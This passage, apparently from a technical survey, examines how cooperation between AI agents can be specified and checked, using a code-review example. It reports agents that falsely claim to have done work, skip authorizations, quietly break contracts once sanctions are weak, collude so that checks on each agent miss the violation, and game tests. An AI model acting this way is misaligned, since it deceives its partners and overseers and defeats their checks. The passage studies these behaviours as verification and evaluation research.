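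An older example of an agreement between rivals comes from Diplomacy, a board game about war in Europe. Its seven players negotiate in each round and then all move at once, and the rules don't bind them to their promises. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) describes agents that make contracts about the next turn. A contract between players i and j is a pair of sets (Rᵢ, Rⱼ), where Rᵢ contains the moves that player i may still make. Under the "Peace" contract, neither player may move into a province that the other occupies, enter or hold the other's supply centres, or help anyone else do so. Checking compliance means testing whether each player's move was in its set, which requires no definition of cooperation.

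At first the researchers made the contracts binding by setting the probability of every excluded move to zero, which is also the idea behind constrained generation. Agents that could agree on Peace won up to 1.56 times as often as agents that couldn't negotiate, and agents whose contracts specified each side's exact moves won up to 2.49 times as often. Other kinds of restriction might do better than Peace, but the result suggests that much of the gain came from planning moves together, not just from avoiding attacks. Diplomacy players can write such plans down because every useful act is on a finite list of legal moves, which code reviewers don't have.

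Kramár and colleagues then let agents break their contracts. One type accepted a contract, assumed that its partner would keep it, and chose the move that was best for itself. These deviators won two to three times as often as agents that kept their word. In response, the researchers built sanctioning agents, which spend the rest of the game trying to lower a deviator's chances as well as raise their own. When most agents were sanctioning agents, deviators won much less often than sanctioning agents did.

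Finally, the researchers tuned a deviator against six sanctioning agents. It kept its contracts until the gain from breaking one was large and the other players' ability to retaliate was small. It honoured at least 99.7% of its contracts. Under Peace, it deviated on average around turn 82 of about 101, and won 53% of the games in which it deviated. Overall it won only 1.7% more often than the sanctioning agents, so the threat of sanctions removed most of the profit. Until it deviated, it behaved exactly like an agent that always keeps its contracts. A partner that could read its code, as FairBot does, would have found the thresholds at which it would break a contract.

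Many of the rules in these systems protect someone other than a partner:

| Source | Rule | Whom it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Ask before paying anyone outside the family | The user |
| Kamath and colleagues | Look up the customer before opening an order | The customer |
| Kamath and colleagues | Send refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card | The shop |
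| Xiao and colleagues | Get approval before a refund and stay under the limit | The operator |
| Xia and colleagues | Only one agent at a time may use a shared resource | The whole team |
| Albayaydh and Zhao | Don't move the deadline | The other negotiator |
| Kramár and colleagues | Stay out of the partner's provinces | The other player |

The rules for the operator and the rules for a partner can have the same logical form. For example, "no refund without approval" and "no merge without approval" differ only in the events they mention. But an operator can relax its own rule at any time, so a partner needs evidence that the rule is still in force. McCann's design helps provide that evidence because each record in its log includes a cryptographic hash of the previous one, so changing an old record invalidates every record after it. The partner would have to receive the hashes as they are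 produced, since an operator with the only copy could recompute the whole chain.

### Permitted steps that are forbidden together

A sequence of actions can break a rule even if each action is permitted on its own. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, give the example of an employee who may draft payment instructions and approve payments, but may not do both for the same payment. They define a sequence as permitted if every step is permitted and the whole sequence meets a further condition, which can cover the order of the steps, the separation of duties or the total risk. Conversely, a supervisor can approve a whole workflow containing steps that would be forbidden outside it.

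Suppose the date library lets agents merge changes of fewer than 40 lines without a review. Agent A could split its 300-line change into ten changes of 30 lines and merge them all in an afternoon. A rule applied to each change separately would permit every merge. ContrAgent's formulas can refer to running counts, so a daily limit on unreviewed merges would catch this if someone had anticipated the problem and written the limit.

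The problem is harder when different agents take the steps. Agent A could write a change, pass it to agent B to submit under B's name, and then approve it. A's log would show that it approved a change B submitted, and B's log would show an ordinary submission. Only someone who compares the logs, including the messages between the agents, can see that A approved its own work. Dantas and colleagues list this as an open problem, because checking each agent separately can miss collusion.

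Two agents that each meet their own specification may still break a condition on their joint behaviour, which also limits what the Löb argument can establish. Someone first has to divide that condition into rules that each agent can follow on its own, such as "A never approves text that A wrote" and "B never submits another agent's text as its own".

### From English to formulas

The firms will probably write their agreement in English, so somebody has to translate it into formulas. Even experts lose small details when they do this. The shop's policy in τ-bench allows refunds to "an existing gift card". Kamath and colleagues' formula accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card" and doesn't check that the card exists. This makes the formula weaker than the policy, though the refund tool may well check for the card itself.

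Language models can do the translation, with mixed results. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) asked models to write formal specifications for 581 problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces. They ran the specifications on the site's official tests and on inputs that contestants had designed to break one another's solutions. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 77.8% right, other frontier models between 51.1% and 57.8%, and open models about a quarter. The faulty specifications left out conditions on the input, accepted wrong answers or rejected right ones. For example, if the task is to find the first position of a number in a sorted list, a faulty specification might accept any position where the number occurs. When a language model judged the specifications instead, it missed 26% of the failures the tests found.

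The survey by Dantas and colleagues includes an older, worse result. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. Its output followed the language's grammar 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time. The tasks in the two studies differ too much for a comparison to show progress. In both studies, though, a specification could be well formed but wrong, and a proof based on it would give false assurance.

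Rules for agents have the same problem. When Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write AgentSpec rules for household robots, 95.56% of what the rules flagged was hazardous, but they caught only 70.96% of the hazards.

Language models write much better specifications when they can test them against a real system. In *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026), agents read the code of databases and other complex systems and write TLA+ models of them, with conditions that must always hold. Without checks, the agents invent behaviour that the code doesn't have, copy conditions from textbooks, or weaken a condition until it passes. Specula therefore records real runs of the code and rejects any TLA+ model that can't reproduce them. When a model violates a condition, Specula tries to reproduce the violation in the real system. It found 249 bugs in 48 systems, and developers have so far confirmed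 68 of the 89 that the researchers reported.

One case required knowing what the developers intended. The textbook condition allows a database to report an entry as committed only after most servers have saved it to durable storage. MongoDB can be set to report the entry as committed once most servers hold it in memory, which is faster. Specula found from the project's revision history that this was deliberate, so it wrote a weaker condition.

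Two firms with a new agreement have no running code or history, but they can still test a formula on very short invented traces. If both firms say that "approve, edit, merge" breaks the agreement but the formula accepts it, they have found the loophole in the merge rule before any agent can use it. This works well for rules about order, because people can easily judge a trace of three events.

### What the log can hold

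Rules over messages and tool calls are well suited to access, order and deadlines, because the relevant facts are themselves events. They can also cover some kinds of disclosure. ContrAgent can match patterns in a tool's results and in the agent's messages, so the firms could add this rule:

**G(tests_failed → F failure_reported)**
"Whenever the tests fail, the reviewer reports the failure before the session ends."

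An agent that hides a failed test breaks this rule, and the log is enough to prove it because the test result comes from the tool rather than the agent. If a reviewer suspects a fault but runs no test, the log has no such result to check.

Albayaydh and Zhao's auction experiment shows the same limit. Three agents bid for an item, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so bidding one's true value is the best strategy. The protocol requires each agent to commit to a sealed bid and later reveal a matching one. The agent that valued the item most won every time. Its bid equalled its true value in all 30 auctions with Llama 4 Scout, but in only one of 30 with Llama 3.1 8B. The protocol can check that an agent reveals the bid it committed to, but not whether that bid is its true value, which appears only in the agent's private instructions.

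Rules over messages and tool calls can't check effort or quality, for a similar reason. Xiao and colleagues also used ContrAgent to find unsafe behaviour in 571 recorded conversations. It caught 87% of the unsafe ones, and they describe those it missed as "semantic rather than procedural", meaning that the problem was in the content, not the steps. A perfunctory review that takes every required step in the right order has this kind of problem.

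An agent can also break a rule without leaving anyone worse off. In another of Xiao and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.7 broke a rule against sending text to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. It did so in 97% to 99% of the traces in which it completed its task. A firm that counted violations would rate that agent below one that followed every step but gave its partner only token reviews.

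## Judging cooperation by its results

Two firms that want a working date library may not care how their agents produce one. An outcome-level specification is a predicate over the state or the payoffs at the end of a run, regardless of the path that led there. It accepts an agent that breaks a harmless rule about messages but reaches a good result, and a reviewer that repairs a fault directly without filing a review.

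### Three formulas

Let s be the state when somebody checks the result, uᵢ(s) party i's payoff in that state, and bᵢ the payoff that party i would have had without the agreement. The firms could require any of these results:

| Result | Formula | Who can compute it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task is finished | Every agreed test passes on s | Anyone with a copy of the library | As soon as the changes are merged |
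| The joint payoff is high enough | Σᵢ uᵢ(s) ≥ θ | Someone to whom both firms disclose their payoffs in a common unit | Once the effects on both firms are known |
| Nobody is worse off | uᵢ(s) ≥ bᵢ for every i | Each firm for itself, by estimating bᵢ | At the same time, although nobody ever observes bᵢ |

The formulas can give different verdicts on the same exchange. In the earlier table of review payoffs, two full reviews give each agent 6 and two token reviews give each 1. If one agent gives a full review and gets a token one, it gets −2 and its partner gets 9. With θ = 7, the second formula accepts this exchange because the total is exactly 7. The third formula rejects it because the agent that gave the full review would have had 0 with no reviews at all. But the third formula also accepts two token reviews. The second formula accepts only two full reviews if its threshold is above 7 and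 no higher than 12, and the firms can't set that threshold without knowing what full reviews are worth.

The second and third formulas also have the same problems with units and baselines as payoff definitions of defection. The first needs no payoffs, and *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to work much like the firms' own. In each of its 652 tasks, two agents add different features to the same open-source code. The features are compatible, but the obvious ways of writing them usually conflict. The agents work on separate copies and can send each other messages. A program then merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. The agents may divide the work as they like, because the tests check only the merged code.

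Even this check needed some judgement, because differences as trivial as indentation can block a merge. Khatua and colleagues trained a small model to resolve such conflicts. Pairs of agents based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, both models from 2025, succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half the success rate of a single agent that wrote both features.

### Mutual gains across partners

One finished task is weak evidence of how an agent would do with a different partner. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines cooperative intelligence as the ability to achieve mutual gains in a wide range of environments and with a wide range of other players. This definition builds on Legg and Hutter's idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

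The tests run in Concordia, a program that simulates social situations in text. In a resident scenario, most players are copies of the tested agent, which tests whether their cooperation survives a few outsiders. In a visitor scenario, the tested agent joins a majority with different conventions and has to adapt to them. The situations include merchants haggling over fruit, workers deciding whether to strike, and two villages negotiating an alliance against raiders.

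The definition is about gains, but an agent's score depends on the proportion of players in the scenario that play jointly cooperative strategies. Smith and colleagues sorted the possible strategies into cooperative and non-cooperative ones in advance. Scoring this way avoids having to compare one player's payoff with another's, but it works only where somebody can label the strategies beforehand. The designers of a simulated strike can do this, but the two firms can't.

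In a 2024 contest, 25 teams built agents on the same small model, Gemma 2 9B. The average score was 0.426, where 0 is the lowest possible score in each scenario and 1 is the highest. Only five agents did significantly better than a baseline called the rational agent. The expected score fell by 10 to 20 percentage points for each of these skills that a scenario required: persuasion, negotiation and discouraging antisocial behaviour. A stronger model might well score higher, so the results are better evidence about the contest's agents than about language models in general.

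### Payoffs in games with listed actions

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, measure payoffs directly. They can do this because every action in their games is on a short list, so the payoffs follow from a table. The games are the Prisoner's Dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game and the Traveler's Dilemma, in which each of two players names a price and the one who names the lower price gets a bonus. Six models played against one another, with instructions to maximize their own points. The researchers compared four ways of supporting cooperation:

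- Repetition: the same players meet again and remember earlier rounds.
- Reputation: partners change each round, but players can see a new partner's record.
- Mediation: players may let a third party choose for them, following a public plan that depends on who else has done so.
- Contracts: players agree on payments to one another that depend on their actions.

In the table below, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the results after a simulation in which models with higher payoffs became more common.

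| Mechanism | Average payoff | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Reputation, including the records of past partners | 0.227 | not measured |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.321 | not measured |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that these mechanisms can sustain cooperation in equilibrium, but everyone defecting is also an equilibrium, so only measurement could show which one the models would reach. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde cautions that the ranking applies to these particular implementations. For the contracts, for example, every model proposed one and all the models voted on the proposals.

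The averages also don't show who gained. Under contracts, a version of Gemini 3 Flash earned 1.138, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 0.557. That was more than Claude earned with no mechanism (0.111) but less than it earned under mediation (0.863). So whether contracts satisfy "nobody is worse off" depends on which alternative is used for bᵢ.

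### Requirements of joint work

Yang and colleagues, who object to judging a team by its success alone, check something else. They define a cooperative task by constraints that the agents must satisfy together before the task can advance:

- Temporal: enough agents act at the same time, for example to lift a heavy object.
- Spatial: enough agents are in the right place.
- Participation: enough agents with the necessary abilities take part.
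- Dependency: the agents already have what the task presupposes, such as a tool.

They use two simulated worlds. In MA-Crafter, agents gather resources. One agent can collect wood without a tool, but coal requires two agents with wooden pickaxes, and a diamond requires three with iron pickaxes. In CUBE, agents push blocks, and a block of weight 3 moves only if three agents push it from the same side.

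A program can check these constraints at every step. For a resource that requires p agents, it counts the agents next to the resource, the agents with the right tool, and the agents trying to collect the resource. The printed formula requires each count to be at least p. The written rules are stricter because the same agents must meet all the conditions. In a team of six, three agents without pickaxes could be next to iron and trying to collect it while the other three carried the right pickaxes somewhere else. Each count would be 3, so the formula would accept an attempt that the written rules forbid.

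Yang and colleagues ran three models in two worlds, in teams of three and six. The agents either sent no messages, followed a leader, or spoke in a fixed order before acting, which makes 36 settings in total. GPT-5.4 had the following average results in MA-Crafter over five runs. A shortfall of 0 means every attempt to collect a resource met the requirement.

| Team | Score | Spatial shortfall | Dependency shortfall |
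|---|---|---|---|
| 3 agents, no messages | 809.0 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| 3 agents, leader | 266.8 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| 3 agents, fixed order | 181.6 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| 6 agents, no messages | 691.4 | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| 6 agents, leader | 230.4 | 0.43 | 0.06 |
| 6 agents, fixed order | 34.6 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

For teams of either size, the agents that sent no messages scored highest and had the largest shortfalls, partly because talking used up the limited time. Messages helped some weaker models. For example, six copies of GPT-5.4-mini scored 141.8 with a leader and 86.8 without messages. Scores also varied widely between runs.

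Neither measure is enough on its own to identify cooperation. One agent can mine stone alone for 10 points apiece, so a team can score well without cooperating. A team that attempts only easy resources has few requirements to meet, so it can miss only a few. Yang and colleagues observed that agents speaking in a fixed order tended to follow the earlier speakers and were slower to move on to more valuable resources. *Coordination Matters* (2026) recommends interpreting both kinds of evidence together, because teams with nearly equal results may coordinate in very different ways.

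Constraints have one clear advantage over final results, because a program can use them before the agents act. Yang and colleagues' repair method predicts which constraints the agents' current plans will violate and has the agents involved talk to one another. In one run, this led a team that had kept gathering wood to start making tools.

### Skilled agents that fail together

A poor result may reflect a lack of skill instead of a failure to cooperate. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) use mazes to distinguish these causes. They make two copies of a six-by-six maze and hide about half the cells in each, so that the copies together show the whole maze. First, a single agent solves the maze with both copies. Then two agents get one copy each and must agree on every move. Because the maze is the same, a lower score for the pair suggests that the agents have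 difficulty working together.

The score is (a − b)/a, where a is the length of the shortest route and b is the distance from the last valid position to the goal. If the shortest route has eight steps and the agents stop two steps from the goal, they score 0.75. Nearly all of the 32 models did worse with a copy of themselves than alone.

Some failures had simple causes. In one pair of Grok 3 agents, the first gave positions as row and column, and the second read them as column and row. The start and the goal had the same coordinates either way, so the mistake wasn't immediately obvious. Scores also depended on which agent spoke first. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1-mini averaged 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini did. o3 typically opened by setting out a coordinate system and asking for the missing cells, which the weaker model could then follow.

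A program can easily check whether a route through a maze is valid, but only once the route the agents agreed on has been identified. Davidson and colleagues let the two agents talk in any format, so they had another language model extract the agreed moves from the transcript. A program then tried many coordinate systems and used the most favourable reading of those moves. Different grading models gave similar averages, but the check still depended on a model's interpretation of the agents' conversation.

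Agents that cooperate well in one setting may not do so in another. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) describes groups of ten copies of one model in which an agent loses nothing by helping others. Groups of o3, which did well in the mazes, reached only 17% of the best possible result, while groups of the less capable o3-mini reached 50%. This supports Smith and colleagues' case for testing agents in many environments.

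### Corrupt success

An agent can also reach the right result by unacceptable means. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) call this a corrupt success in *Beyond Task Completion*. They studied it in τ-bench, the customer-service tasks on which Kamath and colleagues tested their guard. An agent can get full credit on these tasks after skipping an authorization or misinforming the customer about the shop's policy, as long as the final state is right.

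Cao and colleagues start with U, which is 1 if the benchmark counts the task as a success and 0 otherwise. They multiply it by six further factors, each of which is 1 if the agent passes a check and 0 if it fails. The agent must:

1. follow the policy
2. describe the policy correctly
3. do what it claims to have done
4. report data accurately
5. respect the customer's wishes
6. answer the customer's questions

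A single failure makes the product 0.

| | Shop tasks: all successes → successes passing every check | Airline tasks: the same |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% → 58% | 60% → 44% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 61% → 27% | 48% → 30% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 68% → 16% | 40% → 9% |

Depending on the model and the type of task, between 27% and 78% of the successes were corrupt. On the shop tasks, Mistral completed more than Kimi, but fewer of its successes passed every check. Some of the violations would matter just as much between partners. For instance, GPT-5 repeatedly told customers it would do something and then never issued the command.

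GPT-5 judged the transcripts, including its own, so the six checks aren't formal predicates of the kind a proof would need. The researchers read all 131 airline cases that GPT-5 had marked as corrupt and confirmed about 94% to 95% of each model's cases. Some of the others depended on wording, such as whether "forfeited" means the same as "non-refundable". The policy checks also require a written policy, so they miss violations of unwritten standards that experts follow.

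The opposite error also occurs. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) describes an agent that had to book a holiday flat. It found the right one, went to the payment page and stopped, because its developers had trained it not to enter personal and payment details. The standard measure counted this as a failure, although the agent had done every permitted step correctly.

### Luck and blame

A careless review can have a good result by luck. Suppose one change in ten contains a fault, and a careful reviewer finds nine faults out of ten while a careless one finds none. After one review, the merged code is sound 99% of the time with the careful reviewer and 90% with the careless one, so a single good result hardly distinguishes them. If a specification allows at most one faulty merge in fifty reviews, the careful reviewer would meet it about 91% of the time and the careless one about 3%. These figures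 are invented, but they show that an outcome-level specification works much better for a long series of reviews than for one.

Repeating the runs doesn't help if the same flaw in the check keeps producing undeserved successes. Cao and colleagues found that τ-bench's simulated customer sometimes ended the conversation in the same message in which it confirmed an action. The agent then never carried it out, and some of these runs counted as successes by accident.

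Results are also a poor guide to which agent is at fault. In CooperBench, both agents fail if the merged code fails. In one case, an agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had done so, but the merged code didn't contain the check. Its partner had relied on the report and couldn't verify it without access to the first agent's copy of the code. Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find the causes, which the test results alone would not have revealed. They attributed 32% of the failures to broken or uncheckable commitments and 42% to agents that disregarded what their partner had clearly told them.

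Averaging an agent's results over many partners, as Concordia does, reduces the effect of a single bad partner, but it doesn't show which agent broke a particular agreement. It also doesn't help with a proof, because neither agent can promise a result that both have to produce. Each agent could promise a result that depends only on itself, such as "no change that I approve fails the tests", but an agent could keep that promise by approving nothing.

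### Late effects and gaming

The verdict can also depend on when the results are checked. Suppose a reviewer misses a fault in how the date library handles 29 February. If the tests don't cover that date, the merged code passes in December 2026, and customers may not notice the fault until 2028. The firms could hold back part of a payment until then, but other people will have edited the code by that time, and it will be harder to establish whose review was at fault. Agent A also has to decide whether to review B's next change long before 2028.

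Agents and firms can also aim at the measure instead of the result it stands for. Tests are vulnerable to this because faulty code can pass them, as some did on SWE-bench Verified. Several participants in the Concordia contest reported that their agents scored much higher on the practice scenarios than on the final ones. Smith and colleagues think the agents may have been fitted too closely to the scenarios their makers could see.

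Firms can game payoffs in a different way, because each firm knows more about its own payoffs than anyone else does. A firm can exaggerate how well it would have done alone, then claim that the agreement has left it worse off. It can also manipulate the other firm's baseline. If it stops reviewing properly a month before negotiations begin, even an agreement to exchange token reviews will look like an improvement.

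### The case for outcomes

Even so, the firms want a library that works, and any rule about procedure is only a means to that. An agent can follow such a rule without achieving anything, as token reviews show. Similarly, in CooperBench, agents that could send messages produced fewer merge conflicts than agents that couldn't, but they didn't complete significantly more tasks. One pair agreed carefully on which lines each would edit, as a procedural rule might require, but they never discussed what values their code should use, and the merged code failed.

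Outcome-level specifications also let agents use good ideas that nobody anticipated. Some successful pairs in CooperBench negotiated their own division of the work, which a fixed procedure might have forbidden. For the date library, the firms could rely mainly on results when reviews are frequent and faults appear quickly. It is hard for an agent to lower its fault rate over fifty reviews without finding faults, as long as the firms also count the changes it refuses to approve.

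Where one bad step can do lasting harm, such as leaking a password, the firms would need prohibitions as well. Cao and colleagues use a simple way to combine the two. They multiply them, so a run counts only if the result is right and the agent has passed every check. A trivial violation therefore cancels a good result just as a serious one does. Cao and colleagues suggest weighting violations by the risk they create, but the firms would then have to agree on how much each kind of violation matters.

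## Never, eventually and would have: which promises finite evidence can settle

Whether the firms judge steps or results, a machine can check a promise only against something finite, such as a log or a proof. The logical form of the promise determines how much that evidence can settle. The four clauses below could all belong to the agreement about the date library.

| Clause | Kind | Evidence that would refute it |
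|---|---|---|
| A never merges a change without approval | Safety | One log with an unapproved merge |
| A eventually answers every review request | Liveness | No finite log, since the answer may still come |
| A reviews B's changes as carefully as its own firm's | Hyperproperty | Two runs that differ in who submitted the change |
| Together, A and B can always restore the library | Strategic ability | A reachable state from which no joint plan of theirs is sure to work |

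### Promises about a single run

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) models a system as the set of its possible runs. It represents each run as an infinite trace, so if a run stops, its trace repeats the last state forever. A trace property is a set of traces, and a system satisfies it if all the system's traces are in that set. Most of the verifiers for language-model agents that Dantas and colleagues list use linear temporal logic, whose formulas describe trace properties.

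A safety property forbids something that would show up in a finite part of a trace and that nothing later could undo. An unapproved merge is an example, because reverting it doesn't change the fact that the agent merged without approval. A liveness property requires something that remains possible whatever has happened so far. An agent that has ignored a thousand requests could still answer them all, so no finite log can prove that it broke the second clause.

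Every trace property combines a safety property with a liveness property, as the firms' merge rule does. The formula `¬merge U approve` requires that no merge comes before an approval (safety) and that an approval eventually comes (liveness). By adding "or nobody ever merges", the firms kept the first requirement and dropped the second. Logicians abbreviate the longer rule as `¬merge W approve`, where W stands for "weak until". Setting a deadline for the approval also removes the liveness part, because nothing can undo a missed deadline.

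### Promises that compare runs

A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, and a system satisfies it if the set of all the system's runs is one of those sets. Clarkson and Schneider use response times to illustrate how hyperproperties differ from trace properties. "The mean response time in each run is below one second" is a trace property, because each run passes or fails by itself. If the limit applies to the mean over all runs instead, it is a hyperproperty, because a slow run is acceptable if the others are fast enough.

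The clause about equal care also compares runs. A strict version covers any two runs of agent A that start from the same change and the same instructions, and differ only in which firm submitted the change. Until one of the runs ends, each tool call or comment must match the one at the same position in the other run. Detecting a violation takes the logs of two reviews, because each log contains only one run. Together they can show, for instance, that A ran the tests when its own firm submitted the change but approved it at once when B's firm did.

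Clarkson and Schneider call a hyperproperty k-safety if k finite traces are always enough to expose a violation. The strict version of equal care is 2-safety. In another of their examples, a system holds a secret split into k shares, and its runs together must never output all k. A system that outputs a different share in each of k runs breaks this rule, although no single run reveals the secret.

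They prove that a k-safety hyperproperty of one system is equivalent to an ordinary safety property of k copies running side by side. The firms could therefore run two copies of A on the same change, label each submission with a different firm's name, and have a monitor report the first difference between the reviews. They would also have to control A's randomness, because a language model usually samples its words and may write two different reviews even for the same firm.

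If they can't control it, the firms could compare averages, such as the share of planted faults that A finds in each firm's changes. No finite number of reviews can strictly refute a promise about an average over all runs, because later runs could make up for earlier ones. A large gap over several hundred reviews would be good statistical evidence, but a proof that used it as a premise would have to allow for error.

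Removing some of a system's possible runs can also break a hyperproperty, though it never breaks a trace property. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that arbitrarily chooses whether to output 0, 1 or a secret bit, so its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. Without the first two options, it always outputs the secret. Similarly, suppose A gives both firms a mixture of full and token reviews, and A's own firm then installs a guard that blocks token reviews of the firm's changes. The guard only removes behaviour, but the range of reviews a change might get now depends on who submitted it. A partner that had relied on a proof of equal treatment would need a new proof. The strict version doesn't have this problem because it is a safety hyperproperty, and removing runs never breaks those.

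Statements about knowledge are hyperproperties too. In these logics, an agent knows something if it is true in every run that looks the same to that agent. Black-box tests deter careless reviews only if A can't tell test changes from real ones, and this definition makes that condition precise. *On Hyperproperty Verification, Quantifier Alternations, and Games under Partial Information* (2025) includes a formula for one agent knowing that another doesn't know whether something is true. Applied to the tests, the formula requires that for every run firm B can't distinguish from the actual one, there are two further runs that A can't distinguish from that run, one with a test change and one with a real change.

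Such requirements are still unusual for language-model agents. Barke and Murali list one, which requires that an agent's output not depend on content from a source marked as possible junk. They classify it as a natural extension of existing work, but found most of the single-run temporal rules on their list already in use.

### What an agent would have gained

Suppose firm A claims that its agent kept to the agreement even though it could have gained by breaking it. The first part of the claim is about the run that took place, but the second is about a hypothetical run in which A follows a different strategy and everyone else keeps theirs. Turner's definition of defection compares payoffs in the same way.

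The log records only what happened. Suppose A gives B a full review in two cases, and the logs are identical. In the first case, B would have noticed a token review and stopped reviewing A's changes. In the second, B never checks. A could have gained by breaking the agreement only in the second case, but because the logs are the same, no predicate on the trace can determine whether A could have gained. The Prisoner's Dilemma avoids this problem because its payoff table gives the result of the move the player didn't make.

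Beutner and Finkbeiner (2024), in *Hyper Strategy Logic*, present a logic that can express the comparison. One of their formulas requires, for every agent and every alternative strategy it might follow:

`(¬goal in the deviating run) W (goal in the actual run)`

This means the agent can't reach its goal any sooner by deviating. If the formula fails for A, then A had something to gain from deviating, provided A's firm wants it to reach its goal sooner.

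Model checking for the full logic is undecidable, so no program can give the right answer for every finite system and every formula. Beutner and Finkbeiner can check a large fragment, which roughly requires different runs to use separate strategies. The formula above seems to fall outside this fragment, since its two runs share every strategy except the deviator's.

Some counterfactual statements are easier to check. Finkbeiner and Siber (2025), in *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties*, combine temporal logic with the philosopher David Lewis's account of counterfactuals and an operator for knowledge. Their logic can express whether an agent knows why something happened, and they prove that its model-checking problem is decidable. In code review, such a statement might be "A knows that B would have approved the change if it had included a test".

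### What the agents can do together

The fourth clause is about what A and B are able to bring about, whether or not they ever do it. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman (2002), in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, introduce a logic for such statements, known as ATL. Its main operator, ⟨⟨A, B⟩⟩, refers to a game in which A and B choose their own moves and everybody else may do anything. The formula

**⟨⟨A, B⟩⟩ F working**

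"A and B have strategies that eventually get the library working, whatever anyone else does"

is true if A and B can win that game. To add "always", the firms would require this formula to hold in every state that any run can reach.

The same notation can express the Löb argument's condition that each agent must be able to do its part whatever the other does. In the case where each merge had to wait for the other, ⟨⟨A, B⟩⟩ F merged is true but ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ F merged is false. An older kind of temporal logic can only express that a merge is possible if everyone helps, so it can't distinguish a merge that A can guarantee alone from one that also needs B. But two agents could satisfy the fourth clause and still leave the library broken forever, because a formula about ability doesn't require them to use that ability.

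ATL can't compare one run with another. Beutner and Finkbeiner (2023), in *HyperATL*, add names for runs to a more expressive version of it, and call the result HyperATL∗. Their notation ⟦A⟧ π′ means that whatever strategy A follows, at least one possible run π′ has the stated property. The firms could use it to state what they gain from working together:

**⟨⟨A, B⟩⟩ π. ⟦A⟧ π′. (¬working in π′) U (working in π and ¬working in π′)**

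"Together, A and B can get the library working sooner than A alone could guarantee."

*On Alternating-Time Temporal Logic, Hyperproperties, and Strategy Sharing* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2024) checks a formula of this form on a system with a scheduler and two workers. Work starts in the next step if both workers request it, but one step later if only one does. All three agents together can therefore start work sooner than the scheduler and one worker can guarantee, so the formula is true.

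Checking an ATL formula takes time proportional to the size of the game multiplied by the length of the formula, but the number of states in the game usually grows exponentially with the length of the system's description. For HyperATL∗, each strategic operator can also add a double exponential to the time. Beutner and Finkbeiner's model checker, HyMASMC, had the following times on larger versions of the scheduling problem when checking the simple formula that the scheduler can keep any agent from waiting forever.

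| States in the model | States that a run can reach | Earlier checker | HyMASMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 9 | 0.11 s | 0.41 s |
| 432 | 21 | 6.64 s | 2.06 s |
| 2,592 | 49 | 322.7 s | 24.3 s |
| 15,552 | 113 | over an hour | 347.1 s |

HyMASMC took about 25 to 31 seconds on average to check formulas that compare runs for the model with 49 reachable states. It failed on a model of software development with about 15,000 states. A model of agent B's review that recorded only which of 20 changed files B had opened would have about a million states. The firms could still check a small protocol that left out the content of the reviews and had states such as "not approved" and "approved".

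Alur and colleagues show that checking ATL formulas is undecidable in general when players have only partial information about the state. Two agents with private instructions and separate copies of the code have only partial information. Albayaydh and Zhao knew of no earlier work that used such model checking to test whether language-model agents follow a negotiation protocol. They checked individual messages during the run because that is fast enough for live use.

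### Solve this puzzle, then act

A model checker can settle these questions for a small finite system because it can explore every state. But agents also write and run programs, and a general programming language doesn't limit how long a program may run or how much memory it may use. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, asks what a gatekeeper could establish about such programs before they run. The gatekeeper may read the code, but must support each verdict with a certificate, meaning finite evidence that a machine can check.

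Rice's theorem already rules out a program that always sorts the compliant from the non-compliant correctly. Pérez-Acle's first theorem shows which side of the sorting fails for three rules:

| Rule | Can every violation have a certificate? | Can every compliant program have one? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety: never perform a forbidden operation | Yes | No |
| Confidentiality: publish the same outputs whichever of two values a secret has | No | No |
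| Response: eventually answer every input | No | No |

For a safety violation, the certificate is the number of steps after which the program performs the forbidden operation. Anyone can check it by running the program for that many steps.

Compliance is harder to certify. For any puzzle that a computer search would eventually solve if it had a solution, we can write a program that runs the search and merges a change without approval once it finds a solution. This program is safe exactly if the puzzle has no solution, so a certificate of its safety would also prove that the puzzle has none. If every safe program had a certificate, a computer could settle any such puzzle by searching for a solution and a certificate at the same time, since one of the two must turn up. That would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

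Pérez-Acle gives an example based on Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number from 4 up is the sum of two primes. His program tests the even numbers one by one and performs the forbidden operation if it finds an exception. The code is short and easy to read, but anyone who certified it as safe would have proved the conjecture.

Similar programs show that certificates don't always exist for response. On request number n, one program works on the puzzle for n steps. If it has solved the puzzle by then, it never answers again. Otherwise, it answers the request. This program answers every request if and only if the puzzle has no solution, so compliance can't always have a certificate. Another program answers a request only after solving the puzzle. It breaks the rule if and only if the puzzle has no solution, so violations can't always have a certificate either.

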